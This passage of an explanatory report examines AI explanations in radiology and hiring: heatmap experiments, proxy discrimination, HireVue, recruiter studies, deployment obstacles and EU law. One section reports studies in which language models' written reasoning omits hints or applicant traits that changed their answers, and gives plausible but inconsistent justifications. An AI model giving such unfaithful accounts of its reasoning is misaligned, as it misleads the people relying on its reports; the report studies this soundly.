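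When an abnormality was present, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. When the AI was right, accuracy stayed at 49.2% after the heatmap and rose to 62.6% after the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and to 57.5% after the diagnosis.

A likely reason is that a heatmap can highlight part of a bone even when the model classifies the bone as normal. Without seeing the model's diagnosis, a viewer can't tell whether the bright area is evidence for or against a fracture. Students said the heatmap had changed their minds in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers.

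Viewing conditions were poor, with forty of the participants using a mobile phone and only three using a proper diagnostic screen. Participants were right only about half the time without help, and the AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. The accuracy figures are weak evidence about hospital practice, but the comparison before and after the heatmap is still informative because the same people judged the same images.

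### Getting clinicians to check the advice

A heatmap can expose an AI's mistake only if the clinician examines it critically. An eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, which Ud Din and colleagues discuss, found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. That is understandable, because a physician who finds the advice plausible has no particular reason to examine the explanation.

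AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which annotated advice on chest X-rays clearly helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine but helped radiologists only slightly. The doctors who benefit most from such advice may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong. Training them about AI may not be enough, since Sánchez reports a trial in which physicians with such training were still misled by a model's errors.

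Another proposal is to have radiologists record their own opinion of the image before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's account of the Italian study lists this among the steps toward a safer workflow, and it fits the low rates in the aneurysm and pathology experiments, where clinicians also judged the images on their own. But in the Italian study itself, radiologists who had already made a decision gave in to wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as those who saw the advice first.

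## Explanations in hiring systems

An employer almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, whereas a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to call a mammogram suspicious. A recruiter who follows a wrong score may therefore not find out. If an explanation comes with the score, it can easily become the recruiter's main reason to believe the score.

### From application to score

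Hiring software scores résumés, recorded interviews, games and tests. A résumé ranker usually starts with a parser, a program that converts résumés in different formats into standard fields. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a parser that masks personal details and extracts a list of skills before any model scores the applicant. If the parser misses a skill, the score can't reflect it, and an explanation computed from the parsed fields won't show that the skill was left out.

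Some hiring software scores recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions on camera. Other products score how applicants play short games. Large language models, which generate text in response to instructions, can process the whole application. According to *BiasLab* (2026), HR staff increasingly use general-purpose models to summarise candidates, draft screening criteria and rank applicants.

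*Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) examines vendors' promotional pictures of dashboards for recruiters. In one, the top candidate had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and nothing on the screen explained the ranking. Most of the dashboards carried no notice that the results came from AI, though the products themselves may show more than the pictures do. Applicants typically see only the questions or the game they are given and, later, the decision.

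### A list without sex or race on it

Feature attribution could turn such a grade into a list of contributions, and LIME can highlight the words in a free-text résumé that raised or lowered the score. A list of contributions exposes a misread résumé better than a counterfactual explanation does. If the parser has turned ten years of experience into one, the recruiter will see an oddly small contribution for experience and can check the original.

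Researchers have rarely used SHAP on job applicants. *Explainable AI in Labor Market Applications*, by Pinto, Mello and Garcia, reviewed 29 studies and found six that used SHAP. Only two of the six evaluated candidates, while the others predicted which employees would leave or how well they would perform.

Recruiters may also want explanations to help them defend a match to a client or a supervisor, as they did in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023). That use doesn't require faithfulness, because a plausible explanation works whether or not the model relied on the features it lists.

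Even a faithful list of the features behind a decision can hide discrimination, because a permitted feature can be a proxy, or stand-in, for a protected trait such as sex or race. A postcode can be a proxy for race, and a career break can be a proxy for sex, for example in an employer's formula that subtracts 5 points for every year out of work.

| | Applicant without a break | Applicant with a two-year break |
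|---|---|---|
| Experience (4 years) | +8 | +8 |
| Test result (5) | +15 | +15 |
| Career break | 0 | −10 |
| Model score | 23 | 13 |

Both lists are exact, and neither includes sex. But if 40% of the women who apply and 10% of the men have taken a two-year break, the rule lowers women's scores by an average of 4 points and men's by 1. This 3-point gap doesn't appear in any single applicant's list, but the employer can find it by comparing the rule's average effect on women and men.

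The workbook *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021) suggests telling applicants whether a similar person of a different gender or ethnicity would have had the same result. That comparison can show that a model uses the trait itself. It would miss the effect of the career break, because changing the applicant's gender while leaving the break in place gives the same score.

Amazon built a résumé screener that picked up proxies for gender. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it learned from ten years of mostly male hires and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of all-women's colleges. Highlighting the words that influenced the score would have made the first problem obvious. The second is harder to spot, because the reader has to know which colleges admit only women. Words such as "dance",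 "art" and "engineering" are harder still, because they help to predict a person's gender in a large collection of online biographies but could also be relevant to a job.

### HireVue and the analysis of faces

HireVue, a US vendor, had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers by early 2021 (Maurer, 2021). Some of its assessments scored applicants' facial expressions as well as their words, and assigned traits to the applicants. According to *In re HireVue*, by the privacy group EPIC, the company said its assessments would reveal qualities including "cognitive ability" and "psychological traits". EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias, and that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition (EPIC, 2021).

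HireVue dropped facial analysis from new assessments in early 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. In the company's statement, *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) writes that it did so because, for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than other parts of the assessment did, and added no significant predictive power once the software had analysed the applicant's language. The statement includes no figures. According to EPIC, HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern".

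An attribution could not have settled the dispute. It might have shown that a smile added 3 points to a score, but not whether people who smile in interviews do better work. That requires evidence about job performance, the kind HireVue cites.

After HireVue stopped analyzing applicants' faces, it continued to score what they said, and word choice can also be a proxy for sex or background. An audit by the consultancy ORCAA, which HireVue had hired, concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". However, ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career applicants. In 2023 HireVue announced bias audits of its competency-based and game-based algorithms.

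About 20% of HireVue's customers used the automatic scoring, according to Fortune (2021). The rest had people review the recordings, and those reviewers still see the applicant's face.

### Do explanations help people notice bias?

Many employers count on a person to catch a biased score. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview. Without AI, or with AI that favoured no group, participants picked White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Those who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The recommendations came without reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have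 helped.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in lending rather than hiring. Each of the 350 participants judged two sets of ten loan applicants with help from a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The model used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's college for others, and some of the colleges admitted only women. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of feature contributions.

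Participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender. When it showed the college instead, the chart did not significantly change how fair they thought the model was. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who saw only the prediction. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped participants rationalise the unfair predictions. Participants' accuracy also rose, but the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often, which meant that following the bias improved accuracy.

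The charts helped participants correct the model's bias only after someone else had found it by comparing groups. Before the second set of applicants, the researchers told participants that the model treated women worse and showed them which colleges were linked to women. Participants with the charts then recognised the unfairness and approved more women. For those without the charts, the same information changed their opinion of the model but had no significant effect on the fairness of their decisions.

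*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) reports an experiment that is closer to recruiting. Six hundred members of the public read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters use this kind of sorting to find candidates online. The AI got six of the 14 wrong, mistaking three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

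The researchers trained two models that gave identical recommendations for these biographies. One relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". LIME highlighted the words each model had used, and a third group saw no highlighting.

Participants rated the model shown with job-related words highlighted 3.53 out of 5 for fairness and the one shown with gendered words highlighted 2.54, although both models made the same mistakes about the same people. Highlighting did not improve participants' accuracy. They were right 59.5% of the time without it, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not statistically significant.

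People who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI than people who saw job-related words highlighted, but no better at choosing when to do it, according to a summary of the research by Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*. Without highlighting, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 points more often than male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points, partly because participants misjudged more of the men. Highlighting job-related words widened it. A vendor could therefore make a biased model look fairer, and get people to overrule it less, by highlighting only job-related words.

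### What HR managers understood

Kalff and Simbeck tested explanations on 410 HR managers in Germany. Each manager saw a ranking of applicants without an explanation and then one with a list of important features, counterfactual ("what if?") statements, or the model's general ranking criteria. Average ratings for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale with every type of explanation.

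The researchers also asked the managers whether five statements about the screen were true, false or impossible to tell. The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation, grouped by how much the managers said they knew about AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Guessing would produce 1.67 correct answers on average.

| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
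|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

After seeing the ranking criteria, managers liked the system more but understood it less. The only large improvement was in the group shown a list of important features, which had started with an unusually low score, so part of the gain may be chance. All the managers saw the unexplained ranking first, so practice or fatigue could also have affected their second score. The experiment tested whether managers understood what the screen showed, but not whether the explanations would have changed whom they hired.

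Evidence from real work is scarce. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment at a European public employment agency, where counsellors assessed newly registered job seekers with an algorithm's help from October 2019 to June 2020. Some counsellors also saw SHAP values. The researchers found that explanations can make people more confident in an assessment when the reasons match what they already believed. That extra confidence is unwarranted, because the match doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

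The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls for experiments that compare recruiters under four conditions: working alone, with an AI prediction, with a prediction and a reason linked to evidence, and with a system that can decline to answer or ask for more information. None of the experiments above makes that comparison with recruiters and real applications.

These explanations also leave out the applicants. In studies that Pinto and colleagues reviewed, job candidates strongly preferred face-to-face interviews to AI interviews and wanted to put their experience in context, which a list of contributions doesn't let them do.

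### When a language model writes the reason

A language model that scores job applicants can also write a paragraph of reasons for each score. This resembles a built-in explanation, since the same model produces both, but the paragraph may not describe how the model reached the score. Language models generate text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. A reason written after the score therefore can't have affected it. A reason written before the score can influence it, but so can the résumé itself, so an applicant's name may change the score without appearing in the reason.

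In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested how often reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, acknowledge what influenced them. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that favours answer C. If the model then switched to C, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this method and applies it to 12 models with publicly available weights, including one that Anthropic had already tested.

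When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so length and detail are not signs of faithfulness.

Young used 498 exam questions and found that models acknowledged hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. How the models had been trained affected the rate more than their size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9% for suggestions from the user. These figures depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

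Recruiters would usually see only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the intermediate reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. An employer who keeps the full reasoning therefore has more to check than one who stores only the final answer.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints planted in exam questions significantly more often than models that answer directly. However, such a hint is easier to notice and name than the slight influence of a first name on a hiring decision.

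### Résumés that differ only in the name

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in seven language models that decided whether to interview applicants for a software engineering job. Their program makes two versions of a résumé that differ in one trait and asks the model whether to interview each applicant. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, only the version with a woman's name gets an interview in 60, and only the version with a man's name gets one in 20. The interview rate is then 4 percentage points higher with a woman's name.

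The program next checks the model's reasoning for the 80 pairs with different outcomes. If the reasoning cites gender as a factor in no more than 30% of these pairs, the program reports gender as an unstated influence. The researchers found unstated shifts towards women in five of the seven models, and towards applicants with Black-sounding names in five. Most of these shifts were between 3 and 5 points.

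In the same research, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that had identical finances and differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would probably have found it sensible. Because the same facts can support a sensible explanation for either decision, such an explanation is weak evidence of why the model chose one.

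An explanation that mentions race may also be unfaithful. One race-related trait appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that a trait can still influence a decision when the response mentions it.

In this study, "bias" means any systematic shift, fair or unfair. Some of the paired résumés may also have differed in more than the intended trait, although an automatic check removed 42% of the proposed traits for reasons like this.

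*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) found that gender influenced the salaries that models estimated for job candidates, and that the models' written reasons mostly did not reflect this. The study used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary and wrote a short recommendation for each version. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 2.8%. The recommendations for the female versions contained more words about warmth and fewer about drive and leadership.

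Much of that difference came from the résumés, because the researchers had described the women as "empathetic", for example, and the men as "decisive". So they tested 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both sexes, changing only the name, title and pronouns. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, three of four models still estimated a higher salary for the man. Changing the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect on the wording of the recommendation, so an auditor who read only the recommendations could easily have missed the cause of the pay gap.

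These models favoured men on salary, while the models Arcuschin and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews. The two studies used different tasks and models, and results can change with either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that the direction of racial bias in résumé screening reversed between generations of models and depended on the instructions. An employer therefore can't correct for a known bias once and assume the correction will work for the next version of a model.

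Some influences on a hiring decision can't be traced to particular words in a résumé, so neither a stated reason nor a heatmap can single them out. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu (2025) found that language models favour résumés they have written, even when the content is equally good. In simulations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their résumé were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. If the model responds to style, the cause is spread over the entire text.

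Changing the application and running the model again gives better evidence of what affects a score than asking the model for its reasons. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) systematically varies the characteristics of invented candidates to estimate how much weight the model gives to each. A recruiter could change an applicant's name or remove a career break and compare the scores. Each version needs several runs, because a language model can return different answers to identical requests. The recruiter must also think of the right thing to change. Even the automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues can test only traits that a person or another model has proposed.

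## Why most deployed systems give no explanation

Researchers showed explanations to the clinicians and recruiters in these experiments, but many real products show none. The best evidence comes from medical imaging, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the devices it clears for sale. Between January 2016 and October 2023, it cleared 104 AI products that help doctors read medical images. More of these products gave no explanation than gave any single type. Those that gave one usually showed a location with a box or a heatmap. Five described the finding in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, and one showed similar cases from the training data. No product offered counterfactuals.

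Even that count rests on a loose definition of explanation, one that includes a box drawn around a nodule. If engineers trained the model to draw boxes, the box is the model's answer. It shows the radiologist where to look but not what in the image led the model to put it there. Probably even fewer products show what the model relied on.

The count is also getting old. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026, 60.5% of them from 2023 or later. The list gives each device's name, maker and regulatory category but doesn't mention explanations, so it can't show whether newer products offer more of them. It also doesn't show which devices hospitals use. Many of the devices make no diagnosis that would need explaining. About a quarter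 of the entries are for scanners and other imaging equipment, where AI typically does jobs such as reducing noise.

### Openness about testing

A vendor can report in full how it developed a medical AI model and how well it works without explaining to a radiologist why the model flagged a particular patient. Even this reporting is usually incomplete. The FDA's public summaries of 1,012 AI devices, covering decisions up to December 2024, scored an average of 3.3 out of 17 for reporting on development and performance. Nearly half mentioned no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figures. The average rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA issued guidelines in 2021.

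Public documents contain little detail in Europe too. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 certified radiology products on the information their makers had published, and the scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* cautions that a public summary with little detail may reflect limited disclosure rather than weak testing.

### Little data on hiring

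Hiring software has no official register like the FDA's list, because US employers can buy résumé rankers that no regulator has reviewed. Researchers therefore can't use a register to count how many products give explanations. Kalff and Simbeck examined dashboards shown in vendors' promotional pictures, which are a poor substitute.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from companies and universities who had worked on explaining language software. One, an engineer at a US software company, had worked on matching résumés to jobs. Explanations were a main requirement in that work, but the engineer said the purpose was to debug the model. Nothing in the interview suggests that applicants saw the explanations, though a single case can't show what most vendors do.

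### Training produces only a score

Training examples normally come with correct answers but not correct explanations, so the trained model returns only a score. To add an explanation, somebody has to write or install a second program, test it, maintain it and find a place for it on the screen. Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed complained that nobody properly maintained the explanation software they relied on.

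Many models are developed without explanations before a vendor is involved. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies used any explanation method. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans done at the patient's side, and 15 never mentioned explanations. In three others, the researchers used explanations during development but didn't show them to clinicians. The other two gave explanations to users, but neither tested whether the explanations affected decisions.

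This accounts well for why products start out without explanations, but not for why vendors leave them out, since a post hoc method such as Grad-CAM needs no retraining and can't make the model less accurate.

### Triage products flag cases without marking them

Many imaging products give no explanation because of their regulatory category. About 61 of the 104 products (59%) were triage products. Like HealthPNX, the chest X-ray product described at the start, they alert a radiologist to a suspicious scan but aren't allowed to mark the finding on it. All 14 products for detecting bleeding inside the skull were in this category. The evidence for this cause is stronger than for the others because the limit is written into the rules.

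However, vendors choose which category to apply for. The FDA created the main triage category in 2018, when it authorized software that alerts stroke teams to a possible blocked artery in the brain. Alshahrani counted 85 later clearances in the same category, from 27 groups of manufacturers. A newcomer only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The central study for a triage product tests the software by itself, so the vendor doesn't have to measure how doctors perform with it. A vendor that wanted to add a heatmap would probably have to give up this convenient route. The figures don't measure how many vendors would otherwise have added one.

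A missing heatmap probably matters less for triage than for diagnosis, because a radiologist still reads every scan. The greater danger is that a doctor will take the absence of an alert to mean the patient is fine. A heatmap on the flagged scans wouldn't prevent that mistake. The FDA has reminded hospitals that stroke triage software can't rule out a blocked artery.

### Buyers can't see inside a hosted model

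Many customers send an image or a résumé to the vendor's computers and never receive the model, so only the vendor can run Grad-CAM or integrated gradients.

A customer can still change the input and watch the score, as LIME and SHAP do, but only if the product returns a score. The most common output among the 104 imaging products was a yes or no. Suppose a model raises an alert above 50 points, and covering part of the lung lowers the score from 90 to 60. The customer sees an alert both times and may conclude that this part of the lung didn't matter. Covering two areas at once might switch the alert off, but finding the right combination could take many attempts.

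This obstacle follows from how the methods work, but it is much less clear how often it stops a buyer who wants explanations. It also doesn't explain why vendors, who have the gradients, don't provide explanations.

### Computing time and cost

Some explanations take far more computation than the prediction. The table gives rough estimates for an image model that takes 0.05 seconds to produce a score, assuming that computing a gradient takes three times as long and that the computer does one calculation at a time. For SHAP, the program divides the image into 50 patches and tries 2,000 combinations of them.

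| Output | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 1 model run | 0.05 seconds |
| Grad-CAM | 1 gradient | about 0.15 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | 3 to 45 seconds |
| SHAP, hidden patches filled with grey | 2,000 model runs | 100 seconds |
| SHAP, hidden patches filled from 100 other images | 200,000 model runs | 2.8 hours |

If a vendor charged one cent for each run of the model, explaining a single prediction with the cheaper version of SHAP would add $20 to the prediction's one-cent price. Running the calculations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

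*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* describes an organisation in the insurance industry that wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow to use. When the organisation let it finish, it mostly picked out unusual drivers who affected everybody's premium, so speeding it up would not have been enough. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned delays and high memory use, and said the usual methods become infeasible for large language models.

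For many other products, computing time is a weak reason to omit explanations. Grad-CAM takes a fraction of a second, and so does SHAP on decision trees. A stroke alert can go out immediately, with the explanation following a minute later. An employer that takes a week to review applications can compute the explanations overnight.

An explanation also takes time to read. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people shown detailed diagrams of a model's reasoning took 140% longer to study them and answer questions. Ordinary heatmaps didn't slow people down.

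### Copying, gaming and lawsuits

Explanations can reveal a model that a vendor wants to keep secret. Under the employer's original formula, the applicant's 4 years of experience contributed 8 and the test result of 5 contributed 15. A competitor who sees these contributions can divide 8 by 4 and 15 by 5 to recover both weights, 2 and 3, from a single application. Each explanation of a neural network's decision reveals far less, but a competitor could collect thousands. Three organisations in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* raised privacy concerns, since explanations can reveal information about the model or the people in its training data.

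Vendors also worry about gaming, which means changing an input to get a better score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. The same interviews show that explanations make this easier. One company used a model to classify forum posts as positive or negative. To find out how few words it had to change to reverse the classification, its quality team used gradients to identify the most important words and changed those first. An outsider with the same information could use it to disguise an abusive post.

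The risk depends on the feature, though. Applicants may hide a career break if they learn that it lowers their score, but learning that the test result counts may lead them to study and do better. If a model relies on skills the job needs, the employer risks less by disclosing them.

An explanation could also become evidence in a lawsuit. A rejected applicant might obtain a chart indicating that attending a women's college lowered her score, or a patient's lawyer might find a heatmap that highlighted a tumour the radiologist had dismissed. A vendor might prefer not to create such records. This motive is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* lists concerns that include privacy and misuse, but not lawsuits.

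### Few buyers insist

Vendors have little reason to pay for something that customers don't require. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. More than half wanted to increase trust, and about as many wanted to debug a model, but only three (8.8%) named regulatory compliance as a goal. Explanations were a main requirement for seven of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, an optional extra for five and neither for three. Both groups already worked with explanations, so demand among ordinary buyers is probably lower.

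Regulators can create demand for explanations, but the FDA has applied little pressure so far. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, the agency's draft guidance of January 2025 describes transparency and explainability as "important factors" without making them mandatory. The next section covers what the law requires.

Some financial companies produce explanations because people who can block a model ask for reasons. At the financial companies interviewed for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, every model had to pass an internal audit, and data scientists saw explanations as a way to get it through. One supplier to lenders had risk analysts review SHAP-style contributions before a model went into use, to check that it relied on the features a person would use.

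In other companies the pressure was softer. A research scientist said senior managers strongly advised explainability, but it was sometimes treated as a formality. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 161 studies of how companies deal with fairness, safety, explanation and related matters. Awareness has grown and companies use more toolkits and guidelines, but staff often lack the training and support to apply them. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included any from Asia, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

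### Who gets the explanations that exist

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* describes eight systems in detail. Five provided explanations to engineers, and the other three provided them to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. The paper does not list borrowers, patients or drivers as an audience for any of the eight. The company that supplied lenders hoped to show its explanations to borrowers eventually.

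Engineers have used heatmaps to find faults in models. At one company, heatmaps showed that a model trained to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers responded to the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. But the engineers had to examine the heatmaps one video at a time. They had 100 million frames and no useful way to combine the maps, since the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next.

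These interviews date from 2019, but more recent evidence points the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that explanations are "often generated and discarded" without guiding any action. In their survey, 38.2% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and 44.1% had trouble explaining the results to end users. Three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful, mainly for understanding data and debugging. People who had found the methods useless may have been less likely to answer the survey.

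Researchers propose new explanation methods far more often than they test explanations on users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% tested explanations on users. The model's classifications matched the researchers' own in 22 of 25 spot checks, but the gap is too large for such errors to matter. Vendors therefore have many methods to choose from but little evidence about which ones help customers.

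### Leaving out an unreliable explanation

A vendor may also leave out explanations because it doesn't trust them, which is the most defensible reason. Experiments have not shown that ordinary heatmaps protect clinicians from a model's errors, so a product without a heatmap may be safer than one whose heatmap reassures doctors without good reason.

Many practitioners share these doubts. Eleven of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that existing methods were not good enough for their purposes. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), experts complained of unstable methods whose results they could not reproduce, and many doubted that explanations build trust among end users.

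In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which measures only plausibility. Some organisations in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* had experts vet explanations before users saw them. This has the same weakness, and it could filter out faithful explanations that show the model is relying on a shortcut.

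These studies show that doubts are common, but not how many vendors have dropped an explanation because of them. A vendor that tested a heatmap and found it unfaithful has a much better case for leaving it out than one that never tested any. But even that vendor could tell customers how often the model is wrong and for which patients.

Better methods would not be enough either, because developers often struggle to write for people outside their field. In the experiment in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers had to explain a medical model to its end users. The researchers judged, without testing patients or nurses, that 88% of the solutions would probably make no sense to people without machine-learning expertise. Many used terms such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix", as if written for colleagues. The researchers also judged that 7% of the explanations of individual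 results, and 12% of those of the whole model, were unintelligible even to experts or technically wrong. Enforcing the requirements more strictly in a second round made little difference to those two rates.

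## What the law requires to be explained

When an automated decision denies someone a contract in the European Union, that person can demand an explanation of how the decision was made. Most other rules on AI require less. Some entitle the hospital or employer that buys the software to information about it, and others make employers publish statistics about groups of applicants.

### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

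The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law. Its Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use their data, must provide this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the agency had reached its score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

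An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed CK a better explanation, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to a second court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert wanted the agency to hand over the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

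The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The agency also had to explain why the score it showed CK differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

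The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the choice of explanation to the Austrian judges.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. Under the ruling, a company can no longer decide that by itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. CK may still never see the formula. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow that blanket rule.

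### Would a list of features be enough?

The judgment doesn't mention SHAP, LIME or heatmaps. A short list of features could satisfy it if the list described the calculation correctly and an ordinary person could understand it. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A list of names and numbers shows which data the company used more clearly than it shows how. For example, "Experience: −4" means little to an applicant who doesn't know that the number is relative to the average applicant.

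The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal matter. SHAP with conditional replacement can give points to a feature that the model never uses, so a company that presented those points as its reasons would be describing a procedure it had not followed. A heatmap over a recorded interview would also fail, because it shows only where the model responded.

### When a person makes the final decision

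This right to an explanation covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement. People affected by most of these decisions can also give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

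An organisation can't always avoid these duties by having somebody else make the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

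If software rejects a job applicant for scoring below a cut-off, the applicant therefore has a strong claim to an explanation. The claim is much weaker if a recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one factor among several. Many cases will fall in between, because recruiters who nominally decide for themselves often follow the software. If a radiologist has read a patient's scan, the patient will usually have no claim under this rule.

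### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two further duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks.

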